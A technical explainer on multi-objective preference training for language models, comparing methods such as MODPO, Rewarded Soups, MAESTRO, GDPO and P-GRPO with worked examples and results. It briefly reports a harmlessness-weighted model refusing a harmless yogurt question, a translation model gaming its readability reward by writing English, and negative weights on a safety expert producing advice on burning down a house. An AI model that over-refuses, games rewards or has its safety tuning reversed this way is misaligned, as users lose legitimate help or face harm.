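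Adikari and colleagues do give figures for two other methods. PbMORL pools the teachers' labels, each of which comes with the trade-off the teacher was applying, but learns a reward vector from them and trains a set of policies. FPbRL trains one policy for a fixed fairness goal. The table gives hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible outcomes a set of policies matches or beats. Higher is better, and figures are comparable only within a row.

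| Task | Teachers' aims | LEMUR | PbMORL | FPbRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander (thousands) | Precise landing / saving fuel | 11.0 | 10.9 | 5.1 |
| Hopper (millions) | Speed / saving energy | 3.67 | 2.27 | 0.07 |
| Cheetah (millions) | Speed / saving energy | 48.6 | 49.0 | 0.8 |
| Closing a drawer (millions) | Progress / smooth movement | 2.40 | 3.03 | 2.90 |

LEMUR clearly beat PbMORL on hypervolume in Hopper. On the other three tasks, the difference was within one standard deviation, so pooled labels did about as well when the method kept a reward vector and a set of policies. But LEMUR did better on Cheetah when Adikari and colleagues compared each method's best single compromise, giving the worse-off teacher twice the weight of the other. LEMUR scored 4,886 and PbMORL 3,313.

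In further tests on Cheetah, LEMUR still achieved over 90% of the return of a version trained on the true rewards when the teachers' weights moved apart to 0.9/0.1 and 0.1/0.9. It also learned adequate policies from 260 comparisons per teacher, instead of the default 3,900. In a small test with human teachers, the researchers themselves acted as the teachers and gave 200 comparisons each. They report only that the robot's movement looked like a balance between what the two had asked for.

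### Why researchers rarely go beyond four objectives

In their 2024 overview, Vamplew and colleagues note that most work on multi-objective reinforcement learning considers only two to four objectives. One reason is that the number of possible trade-offs grows quickly with each added objective. If the weights sum to 1 and vary in steps of 0.1, there are 11 combinations for two objectives, 286 for four, 92,378 for ten and about 850 million for 31. Many combinations may lead to the same policy, but the algorithm still has to identify which ones do.

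Bad policies also become harder to discard as the number of objectives grows. If scores on different objectives are independent, one of two randomly chosen policies beats the other on every objective half the time with two objectives, but only 0.2% of the time with ten. Nearly every policy is then on the Pareto front, so the front offers little help in choosing between them.

Developers may not know how many objectives they need. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let people label two options "incomparable" when each is better in some respect, and learn a reward vector from those labels. They assume the number of objectives is known. Finding the smallest number that fits a set of such comparisons is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

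Giving every group its own objective becomes impractical when there are many small groups. The population with one group of 40% and thirty groups of 2% would need 31 objectives, too many to train a set of policies covering every trade-off between them. If developers decide in advance how to weigh the groups against one another, they need only one policy, so the number of groups is less of a limit. Projection Optimization could in principle handle 31 groups this way, although Xiong and Singh tested it with two.

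Developers can also keep the number of objectives small by scoring qualities and treating each person or group as a weight vector over them. LEMUR's largest test is an example, although Adikari and colleagues present it as a test of more objectives. Its four teachers on Cheetah all cared only about speed and effort, in different proportions. A hundred more such teachers would add no new trade-offs, and the same few policies could serve them all. But this works only for tastes that the chosen qualities can describe. If thirty small groups each care about something different, such as jokes, rhyme or quotations from scripture, developers must either add thirty qualities or leave those tastes out.

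## How can one language model offer many trade-offs?

Three policies were enough for every weighting of brevity and completeness in the sleep example because there were only four possible answers. A real chatbot can give far more answers, so even a small change in the weighting may change which answer is best. Developers who want to offer many trade-offs can train a separate model for each, train a few models and combine them, or train one model that takes the weighting as an input.

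### One training run for each weight vector

The simplest approach is to run ordinary RLHF separately for each weight vector, using the weighted sum of the rewards. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) did this in *Which Preferences to Train On?* for 11 weightings of harmlessness and helpfulness, from (0, 1) to (1, 0). With a 7-billion-parameter model, this took 101.94 GPU hours and produced 11 models to store.

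Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, make each run cheaper with multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO), which extends DPO and needs no reinforcement learning. Suppose developers have people's comparisons of answers on brevity and a reward model r₂ for completeness, and the weights on the two are w₁ and w₂. The best policy under the KL penalty satisfies

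$$w_1 r_1(x,y) + w_2 r_2(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + C(x)$$

where C(x) is the same for every response to a prompt. Solving this for the unknown brevity reward r₁ and putting the result into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that trains the policy directly on the brevity comparisons:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{w_1}\Big[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)} - w_2\big(r_2(x,y_w)-r_2(x,y_l)\big)\Big]\right)$$

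With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, this is the ordinary DPO loss. The last term accounts for completeness. Suppose both weights are 0.5, and a one-line answer scores 1 higher than a full page on brevity but 2 lower on completeness. The one-line answer is usually preferred for brevity, but its weighted sum is 0.5 lower. With β = 0.1, the trained policy's odds of giving the one-line answer instead of the full page are therefore about 150 times lower than the starting model's.

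On a safety task, training one model took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with reinforcement learning. MODPO's trade-offs were at least as good in tests with simulated feedback, where the true standard was known. But MODPO still needs more runs as the number of weight vectors grows. Eleven runs would take 44 GPU hours, compared with 28 for two reinforcement-learning runs, one for each objective.

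### One expert for each objective

Those two runs are enough if developers can combine the resulting models, called experts, whenever someone asks for a particular trade-off. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) do this in *Rewarded soups* by taking a weighted average of the experts' parameters. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, each parameter of the merged model is 0.8 times the first expert's value plus 0.2 times the second's. The merged model is no bigger than one expert, so it takes no more compute to run.

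Averaging the experts' parameters is not guaranteed to work, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. In a toy model that outputs a × b, an expert with a = 2 and b = 3 and an expert with a = −2 and b = −3 both output 6, but averaging their parameters gives a model that outputs 0. Rame and colleagues rely on the empirical finding that experts fine-tuned from the same starting model keep similar parameters, and that the merged model usually scores at least as well on each reward as the average of the experts' scores. This fails for models trained from scratch.

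On two summarisation tasks, averaging two LLaMA-7B experts gave almost the same Pareto front as training a separate model for each weighting of the rewards. It was slightly worse for news articles and slightly better for Reddit posts. The other text tests were easier because their reward models all measured whether an answer was adequate, so their scores conflicted less.

In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested weight averaging on preferences that directly conflict. They trained six expert models in three opposing pairs: simple or expert-level, concise or informative, and friendly or unfriendly. Averaging the weights of one expert from each pair gives any of the eight combinations. They compared these merged models with a single model trained on all eight combinations and given the desired preferences in the prompt. GPT-4 chose the merged models in 53% of comparisons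 (leaving out ties), but human judges preferred the single model in 56%. This disagreement matters because most results in this area rely on reward models or GPT-4 as judges.

Averaging experts makes it easier to add preferences. To add sassy and sarcastic answers, Jang and colleagues trained two more experts, while the single model had to be retrained on 16 combinations of preferences.

#### When averaging parameters misses the target

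Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, show how averaging can miss the best compromise, using a model with only two parameters, x and y, and two rewards:

$$r_1 = -(x-1)^2-(y-1)^2, \qquad r_2 = -(x-3)^2-4(y+1)^2$$

The experts' best points are (1, 1) and (3, −1), and averaging them gives (2, 0). But with equal weights, the best point is (2, −0.6), because r₂ falls steeply as y moves away from −1. The average reward is −2.6 there and −3.5 at (2, 0).

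Their remedy is to train each expert on a mixture of the rewards, such as 60% r₁ and 40% r₂ for one and the reverse for the other. Averaging these two experts gives about (2, −0.58), almost as good as the best point. In tests on helpfulness and harmlessness with Llama 2, the method's hypervolume was 1.24, compared with 1.06 for averaging single-objective experts.

However, a user who wants weights of 0.8 and 0.2 needs twice the first expert's parameters minus the second's, since 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8. Any trade-off more extreme than the training mixtures requires such extrapolation. This may be why Lee and colleagues found that the front collapsed with 60–40 mixtures, whereas 70–30 mixtures made Bone Soups the strongest of the older methods they tested.

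#### Combining probabilities

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, combine the experts' outputs instead of their parameters. A fully trained expert for reward rᵢ gives each response a probability proportional to π₀ · exp(rᵢ/β). If we raise each expert's probability to the power of its weight and multiply the results, we get

$$\prod_i \pi_i(y\mid x)^{w_i} \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)\Big)$$

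This is exactly the policy that a separate training run with those weights would aim for, which is why Projection Optimization uses the same rule. Shi and colleagues approximate it by applying the rule one token at a time. Suppose a brevity expert gives a full stop a probability of 80% and the word "and" 20%, while a completeness expert gives them 10% and 90%. With equal weights, the combined probabilities are 40% and 60%, so the sentence is more likely to continue than to end.

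With three equally weighted objectives (helpfulness, harmlessness and humour), this method's overall reward was 12.8% higher than that of averaging parameters. It did worse than separate runs at balancing harmlessness against humour, and it has to run every expert for every token. But the experts only need to share a vocabulary, so Shi and colleagues could combine a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter general models.

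### One model that takes the weights as an input

A single model can learn to give different answers for different weights on the objectives. Lee and colleagues describe several earlier methods. Rewards-in-Context puts a target score for each objective in the prompt and fine-tunes the model on examples labelled with the scores they received. Developers must therefore know each reward's range and convert the weights into target scores. MO-ODPO puts the weights themselves in the prompt, generates pairs of responses, and applies the DPO loss as if a person had preferred the response with the higher weighted sum of rewards.

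Other methods build the weights into the network. Panacea uses them as scaling factors inside adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that developers train while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related method, Conditional Language Policy, which injects the weights into the attention layers.

The table compares the main methods. The GPU hours cover 11 trade-offs between two objectives and come from Lee and colleagues, who developed MAESTRO.

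| Method | Models to train | Models run per answer | Main requirement | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reinforcement-learning runs | One per weight vector | One | Enough runs to cover people's weights | 101.9 |
| MODPO | One per weight vector | One | Comparisons on at least one objective | – |
| Rewarded Soups | One per objective | One, after merging | Same architecture and starting model | 18.5 |
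| Bone Soups | One per objective | One, after merging | As above, and a suitable mixture | at least 18.8 |
| Multi-objective decoding | One per objective | All the experts | Same vocabulary | – |
| Rewards-in-Context | One | One | Known reward ranges | 20.1 |
| Panacea | One | One | Adapter parameters for each objective | 20.4 |
| MAESTRO | One | One | A model that can follow weights in its prompt | 8.95 |

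For the methods that use reinforcement learning, GPU hours depend mostly on the number of runs. One run took about 9.3 GPU hours, two took 18.5, and eleven took 102. MAESTRO needs only one run, but a developer who wanted a single fixed trade-off would save almost no GPU time by using it.

### Which weights should the model practise on?

A model that takes weights as input has to train on examples of them. Developers usually draw the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1 and has one parameter per objective. With two objectives and parameters (1, 1), every weighting is equally likely, and one of the two weights exceeds 90% in 20% of draws. With (5, 5), most draws are close to equal weights, and only 0.2% have a weight above 90%. With (0.5, 0.5), many draws are near the extremes, and 41% have a weight above 90%.

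Lee and colleagues found that sampling at (5, 5) worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness, but for humour and helpfulness it produced a front that covered only a small range of trade-offs. Sampling at (0.5, 0.5) recovered much of the missing range. No fixed distribution they tried was best for both pairs, and developers can't tell in advance which will suit a new pair.

Maximising the average over a fixed distribution of weightings can also worsen results for those that rarely come up. If 10% of the draws come from a difficult region, a change that lowers scores by 1 point there and raises them by 1 point everywhere else increases the average by 0.8 points.

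#### How MAESTRO works

MAESTRO changes the distribution as training proceeds. The prompt opens with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each objective and the user's question. Training pursues the goal

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{a}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}\sim \mathrm{Dir}(a)}\big[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi}(\mathbf{w})\big]$$

where **V**^π(**w**) contains the policy's average rewards when its prompt states the weights **w**. In each round, the algorithm does three things:

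1. It draws eight weight vectors, generates a response for each and scores the responses.
2. It shifts the Dirichlet distribution towards weights whose responses scored poorly.
3. It draws 64 weight vectors from the new distribution and trains the policy on them with PPO.

The update in step 2 is

$$a_i \leftarrow a_i\, e^{-\delta g_i}, \qquad g_i = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8}(R_j-\bar R)\Big(\log w_{ij} - \psi(a_i) + \psi\big(\textstyle\sum_k a_k\big)\Big)$$

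Here w_ij is the weight on objective i for response j, R_j is that response's weighted score, R̄ is the average of the eight scores, and δ is the step size (0.1 for two objectives). The digamma function ψ is used to compute the average of log w_i under the current distribution, so the last bracket is positive when objective i has more weight than usual.

Suppose both parameters are 1, and a response to equal weights scores 0.2 below the average. The bracket is 0.31 for both objectives, so both parameters rise slightly and later draws fall closer to equal weights. If the poor score came from weights of 0.9 and 0.1 instead, the brackets would be 0.89 and −1.30. The first parameter would rise and the second would fall, so later draws would put more weight on the first objective.

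For this update, MAESTRO replaces each reward with a number close to the response's rank among the eight, so that objectives with larger scales don't dominate. The policy still trains on the original rewards. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the update is a heuristic, not an exact gradient of the stated goal.

The goal itself also has a weakness, because a low weighted score doesn't always mean that the policy needs more practice. In the sleep example, a policy that already gave the best answer for every weighting would still score lowest, at about 6.4, when brevity had a weight of 0.375, because the best possible score is lower where the objectives conflict. In the experiments, the distribution did settle on trade-offs in the middle. Looking for the largest gap between the actual and the best possible score would avoid this problem, but it would require knowing the best possible score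 for each weighting.

#### What the experiments found

Lee and colleagues trained Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on two sets of chat prompts, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, and on summaries of Reddit posts. The table shows averages over five runs, and higher numbers are better. The last two columns show the lowest weighted reward among the 11 weightings tested.

| Method | Hypervolume, harmless / helpful | Hypervolume, humorous / helpful | Hypervolume, summaries | Lowest reward, harmless / helpful | Lowest reward, humorous / helpful |
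|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 | 0.02 | −0.05 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 | 0.76 | 1.08 |

MAESTRO clearly did best on the two BeaverTails pairs. Its lead on summaries was well within the variation between runs, and its lowest reward there was worse than three other methods' lowest rewards. The two summary objectives were to state the main point and to add nothing that the post doesn't say. These hardly conflict, so there was little trade-off to learn.

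MAESTRO matches or beats separate models trained for each weighting, though this comparison appears only in plots, not in the table. The result is surprising because a model trained for one weighting could in principle do whatever the shared model does at that weighting. The separate models probably didn't reach the best performance they could have.

On HH-RLHF prompts, adjusting the distribution during training worked better than the best fixed distribution. The gain was modest for harmlessness and helpfulness and much larger for humour and helpfulness. Lee and colleagues also rescored the harmlessness and helpfulness answers with reward models that none of the methods had used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, while Rewards-in-Context fell far behind.

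### Unusual mixtures and unlisted tastes

These methods work well for people in the long tail who want an unusual mixture of common qualities, such as 85% brevity and 15% humour. A person can have that mixture even if nobody else wants it, and developers don't need to find similar people or train a reward model for that person.

But MAESTRO gives extra training to weightings with low scores, regardless of how many people want them, so the extra training does not necessarily go to rare preferences. Suppose 98% of users want roughly equal harmlessness and helpfulness, while 2% want almost pure helpfulness. If scores are lowest near equal weights, MAESTRO will train mostly on the weightings that the 98% want.

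Changing the weights also can't add a quality that isn't among the objectives, such as humour, although a prompt-based model may be able to do this somewhat. Lee and colleagues trained a policy on one pair of objectives, then named the other pair in the prompt. Its answers covered four to five times as wide a range as the starting model's did with the same prompts. However, both pairs included helpfulness, so only one objective was new, and the model could already recognise humour or harmlessness from its earlier training.

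These methods would scale poorly if every rare taste had its own objective. With 31 objectives, multi-objective decoding would have to run 31 experts for every token. Training on uniformly drawn weights would almost never cover someone who cares mainly about one objective, because the chance that one of the 31 weights exceeds one half is about 3 in 100 million.

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) tested a different method with up to ten objectives. The method needs no stated weights because it steers each part of the answer towards whichever objectives are scoring lowest. It consistently beat a version that weighted all the objectives equally, but with both versions, the reward on the lowest-scoring objective fell as the number of objectives rose.

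### Who sets the weights?

Xie and colleagues mention that Microsoft's Bing Copilot once offered people a simple choice between more accurate, more balanced and more creative answers. MAESTRO accepts any percentages, but the effect of a percentage depends on the scale of each reward. If the completeness scores in the sleep example ran to 100 instead of 10, equal weights would select the full page instead of the tight paragraph.

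Equal steps in the weights don't produce equal changes in the answers either. With the original scores, raising the weight on brevity from 0.40 to 0.65 doesn't change the answer, but raising it from 0.65 to 0.70 replaces the paragraph with a single line.

The name of an objective can mislead people too. On HH-RLHF prompts, policies with a high weight on harmlessness refused to answer a question about the health benefits of yogurt, which a user who asked for a harmless answer would hardly expect. They refused because the harmlessness reward model gave high scores to such refusals.

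Developers could instead infer a person's weights from choices. If Ben reliably picks the single line over the tight paragraph, his weight on brevity must be above two-thirds. Each further choice can narrow the range, but real choices are noisy, and 30 comparisons can still leave a large error when estimating two numbers. Developers could also avoid numbers by offering a small set of ready-made policies and letting people compare the answers and pick a policy. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) studies how to cover many weight vectors with such a set.

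*Preference Orchestrator* (2025) predicts suitable weights from each prompt. It can assign different weights to a request for a joke and a medical question, but Ana and Ben get the same weights if they type the same question about sleep.

It is less clear how well people can choose weights for themselves. In the experiments on MODPO, merged experts and MAESTRO, researchers set the weights or assigned the preferences, so the experiments tested whether a model follows the weights, not whether people choose weights that suit them. In PRISM, people's stated priorities were weakly linked to the reasons for their choices, which gives some reason to doubt that people would choose well.

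Developers also have to decide which weights to allow, because anyone who can set them freely can use a safety expert to make the model more dangerous. Shi and colleagues found that their method works with negative weights, which steer the model away from an expert's objective. With a weight of 5 on the helpfulness expert and −4 on the safety expert, the harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9, and the model gave enthusiastic advice on burning down a house.

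## How are rewards kept apart within a single training update?

Even when each objective has its own reward model, an objective can lose nearly all its influence on training when developers combine the rewards. They have to do this at some point because an update changes each of the policy's parameters only once. They can put the rewards on a common scale before adding them, work out a separate parameter change for each reward and look for a compromise between the changes, or maximise one reward while keeping another above a minimum.

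### Adding first or normalising first

GRPO normalises each response's reward within a set of responses to the same prompt to get the response's advantage. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. According to *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the usual practice with several rewards has been to add them up and normalise the total.

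Suppose four responses have these scores on two rewards:

| Response | Reward A | Reward B | Advantage if we add, then normalise | Advantage if we normalise, then add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | −1.39 | −0.34 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | −0.28 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0.28 | −0.55 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 1.39 | 0.34 |

Reward A alone would give −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so B has little effect if we add the rewards before normalising. If we normalise each reward before adding them, one point of B counts for as much as 4.5 points of A, and the second response scores highest.

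Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that adding rewards together before normalising them gives the most weight to whichever reward varies most. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. Normalising each reward before adding them makes both correlations 0.71.

One experiment trained a small Llama model to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under GRPO, the model avoided difficult Japanese words until it stopped writing Japanese altogether. One output written in English scored 0.99 for readability. GPT-4o-mini rated the GRPO model's output above the original model's in only 36% of comparisons, compared with 69% for a model trained with each reward normalised separately.

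GDPO, from researchers at NVIDIA, uses the same separate normalisation and then applies the weights:

$$A(y) = \sum_{k} w_k\, \frac{r_k(y)-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of reward k over the set of responses. A last step normalises the totals across the whole batch of prompts, so they don't grow with the number of rewards.

A reward's weight can lose its effect if developers apply it before normalisation. Suppose they add the weighted rewards together before normalising, all four responses fail the main task, and one of them earns a small side reward. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the side reward's weight, so that response has an advantage of 1.73 whether the weight is 1 or 0.01. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind with AI agents, in which training collapsed at every weight tested over a tenfold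 range.

Liu and colleagues also argue that adding the rewards before normalising them loses information. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that changing a response's scores without changing their weighted sum never affects its advantage under GRPO, but can affect it when each reward is normalised separately. This added sensitivity is an improvement only if the weighted sum was wrong. Developers who value a point of reward A and a point of reward B equally should want equal sums to count equally. Separate normalisation replaces their weighting with one that depends on which responses the model sampled.

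#### Does separate normalisation work better?

GDPO usually did better than GRPO in the GDPO experiments. On a tool-use benchmark, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it followed the required format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. On AIME, a set of competition maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.1% with GDPO and 50.2% with GRPO, and it exceeded a length limit in 0.2% of its answers with GDPO and 2.1% with GRPO. Before training, the same model scored 55.4% but exceeded the limit in 86% of its answers. GRPO was slightly more accurate on two of the other four maths benchmarks.

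*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller difference between GDPO and GRPO when training coding models of four sizes on seven rewards. The two methods were within 0.2 percentage points of each other at three sizes, and GDPO was 1.6 points ahead at the largest. The paper's own method did best at every size, although it still sums the rewards and changes only the divisor. The new divisor affects the size of each prompt's update but not how its responses rank.

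*What Broke & Why* (2026), a log of training runs, reports that none of four GDPO variants beat a single reward that counted side objectives only for correct answers. Two of the four failures involved a crash or a lack of memory, so those two are weak evidence against GDPO.

Liu and colleagues recommend gating, where the model earns one reward only if it meets another objective, when one objective is much easier than the other, because changing the weights may then have little effect. Halving the weight on the length reward hardly changed how often the maths model broke the length limit. When the model earned the length reward only for correct answers, its accuracy on AIME under GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, though 12.3% of answers then broke the limit. Gating suits a strict priority such as correctness, but if developers gated a small group's reward behind the majority's, the small group's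 preferences would count only once the majority's were satisfied.

#### Normalising away the stakes

Each of GDPO's rewards measures a quality of the model's response. If each one instead measured how satisfied a group of people was, normalising the rewards separately would keep a group from losing influence just because its scores have a narrow range. But it would also remove information about how much each group has at stake.

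In the college-application example, training on the sum of the groups' rewards, weighted by group size, keeps the grant information because low-income users lose so much without it. If we compare one answer with the information and one without, and normalise each group's scores before summing them, the answer without it scores +1 for the high-income 80% and −1 for the low-income 20%. These scores no longer reflect how much each group gains or loses, so they act as votes again. The weighted sum is +0.6, and training drops the information.

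Equal weights would ignore the groups' sizes, but they would also give full influence to a group that barely cares which response it gets.

### Comparing each group with its own history

Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), at Apple, propose P-GRPO in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*. It keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the rewards for each preference group p, and computes

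$$A(y) = \frac{r(y)-\mu_p}{\sigma_p}$$

Keeping rewards apart is meant to stop the majority's scale from setting the baseline. Suppose responses usually score about 0.8 with majority users and about 0.3 with minority users. A response that scores 0.4 with a minority user looks poor against the majority's average, even though it is better than that group usually gets.

However, GRPO has this problem only if one set mixes scores from different groups, and in the paper's algorithm each set of responses is for one user. An appendix gives another explanation. With pass-or-fail rewards, the average size of a GRPO advantage is 2√(ρ(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the group's pass rate. That is 1.0 for a group that passes half the time but only 0.6 for one that passes 10% or 90% of the time. But P-GRPO doesn't correct this imbalance, because its advantages have the same average size as GRPO's if all of a group's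 prompts have the same pass rate.

GRPO and P-GRPO differ when some prompts are harder than others. If every response to a prompt passes, GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero, and the policy learns nothing from them. Under P-GRPO, if the group's usual pass rate is 10%, each of those responses gets an advantage of +3.

Wang and colleagues tested P-GRPO on predicting which film a person watched next, using an 8-billion-parameter model and ten clusters based on age, gender and occupation.

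| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best- and worst-served clusters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| Normalising by cluster within each batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| VPL | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

P-GRPO was the most accurate, but it narrowed the gap between clusters by only about a point. Some of the accuracy gain came from using history at all, since one running average for everybody reached 73.0%. With 50 clusters, accuracy fell to 74.1% and the gap widened to 26.9 points, probably because some clusters had too little data, so the method may work poorly for a long tail of small groups.

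P-GRPO doesn't change how often a group's members appear in training. *EQPO* (Dai, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives small groups more weight by dividing each group's advantages by the product of its average reward and the square root of its size. If two groups have equal average rewards but one is a hundred times larger, the smaller group's share of the update rises from 1% to 9%. In the population with one group of 40% and thirty of 2%, the large group's share would fall to 13% and each small group's would rise to 2.9%.

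In tests on medical images, this reduced the spread in diagnostic performance between demographic groups by 44% compared with GRPO. All patients want a correct diagnosis, so giving one group more weight doesn't have to hurt another, but it usually would if the groups had conflicting preferences.

### Looking for a step that harms no objective

Another family of methods combines gradients instead of scores. A reward's gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises that reward fastest. When two gradients conflict, following their sum may raise one reward and lower the other. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) instead looks for the shortest weighted average of the gradients g_i:

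$$\min_{\alpha}\Big\|\sum_i \alpha_i\, g_i\Big\|^2, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

A small enough step along the shortest weighted average of the rewards' gradients raises every reward, unless that average is zero. In that case, no direction raises them all at once, and training stops.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* that MGDA improves all objectives at the same rate, even if one is nearly as good as it can be and another could still improve a lot. Their method, GAPO, first divides each gradient by its length, so objectives with longer gradients improve faster. The table shows the difference for a two-parameter model with gradients (4, 0) for reward A and (−1, 1) for reward B.

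| Method | Direction of the step | Rate of change in A | Rate of change in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of gradients | (3, 1) | 12 | −2 |
| MGDA | (0.15, 0.77) | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| GAPO | (0.15, 0.35) | 0.59 | 0.21 |

Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to be helpful and harmless. On one test set, the model trained with GAPO scored 7.5 for helpfulness and 7.9 for harmlessness, while the one trained with MGDA scored 7.3 and 5.9. These scores came from the same reward models that guided the training, but GPT-4o also rated the GAPO model well on both.

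The researchers compute gradients only for the model's last layer to save memory, so a step that looks harmless there may still lower a reward once the rest of the model changes. A second version of GAPO lets users weight the objectives but loses the guarantee. In the example above, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would make B fall. This version did better than a weighted sum of rewards when the weights were fairly even and slightly worse when they were uneven.

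*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to DPO. It starts from the weighted sum of the gradients and adds a correction towards objectives that the sum serves badly. The correction can favour a low-weight objective too strongly, so the method caps each objective's coefficient in the correction at its weight. The cap is a drawback for a small group. If the group's weight is its 2% share and the correction would have been split evenly between it and everyone else, the cap lowers the group's coefficient from 0.5 to 0.02 and leaves the other at 0.5.

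They tested the method on Reddit summaries, where the better summary was also the longer one in 60% of comparisons. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, an 8-billion-parameter model improved on both quality and conciseness, while two rival methods improved only quality. The method may take a better path during training, but their convergence proof shows that it settles at a stationary point of the ordinary weighted loss, so developers still have to choose the weights.

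*A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranks objectives by priority and removes from each objective's gradient any part that overlaps with the gradients of higher-ranked objectives. In the algorithm as written, however, this step only expresses the summed gradient in new coordinates. Only a later step, which limits each coordinate, keeps the rewards apart.

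A rule that no objective may get worse lets even a very small group block any change that hurts them. The majority can do the same, so the rule protects whatever the starting model does. Suppose that model gives the sleep plan 90% of the time, some people want the plan, others want the single line, and the policy can't tell who is asking. Any change that helps one group hurts the other, so the policy stays at 90%.

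### Holding a reward above a minimum

Developers can avoid this deadlock by setting a minimum average, t, for the second reward and maximising the first subject to that minimum, with the usual KL penalty. In practice they train on r₁ + λr₂, raising the multiplier λ when the second reward averages below t and lowering it when the average is above t.

Safe RLHF, introduced in 2023, is the best-known example for language models. It trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then trains the language model to maximise helpfulness while keeping harm below a limit. When Li and colleagues applied it to their Mistral model, the helpfulness score rose from 2.3 to 5.0, but harmlessness stayed at 1.8. They suspect that the model nearly met the limit before training, so the multiplier that sets the weight on harm fell quickly and harmlessness stopped affecting the training.

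About 32% of the trained model's responses still counted as harmful. A multiplier that adjusts to the average lets very safe responses offset harmful ones. This is the difference between scalarised expected returns (SER) and expected scalarised returns (ESR). GAPO treats harmlessness as a second objective instead of a constraint. Gated rewards keep a threshold but apply it to each response separately.

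If the second reward is a group's satisfaction, the multiplier keeps rising until the group reaches its minimum, however small the group is. This works only if some policy can satisfy all the minimums at once. Someone also has to set the minimums, since people's choices don't show what level of reward is acceptable.

### When a small group is missing from the batch

None of these methods can learn anything new about a group's preferences from a batch that includes no feedback from that group. When each prompt comes with a particular user's preferences, as in P-GRPO, a batch of 32 prompts has a 52% chance of including nobody from a given 2% group. A batch of 512 almost certainly includes someone from that group, but it has a 60% chance of including nobody from a given 0.1% group. When a group is missing, P-GRPO still has the group's past average, and a constraint still has its last multiplier,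 but neither gets new evidence from the batch.

A separate reward model for the group avoids this problem because it can score every response, regardless of who wrote the prompt. But the samples may still not include the response the group wants. If the policy produces that response once in a thousand samples, a set of 16 includes it only 1.6% of the time. In every other set, a reward given only for that response is zero for every sample, so normalising it changes nothing.

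When the response does appear, dividing by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of 3.9. That helps a rare preference but also makes training less stable. *TRiMS* (2026) therefore divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which reduces the effect of rare successes.

Mao and colleagues faced a similar shortage of feedback on a shopping site, where smartphones got many clicks and likes but niche categories such as ceremonial items got almost none. They adjusted the feedback for how often people had seen each item, and raised the scores of phrases similar to well-liked ones. The raised scores fill the gaps with guesses based on more popular products, which may be wrong where tastes differ.

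### What published recipes do

DeepSeek-V3.2, released in 2025, combined rewards for correct outcomes with length penalties and a reward for consistent use of language. According to Liu and colleagues, it subtracted the mean from the total reward but didn't divide by the standard deviation. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also leaves out the division, because dividing makes scores of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 look as different as 0, 0.5 and 1. But when Liu and colleagues left out the division in training on tool use, the model never learned the required format.

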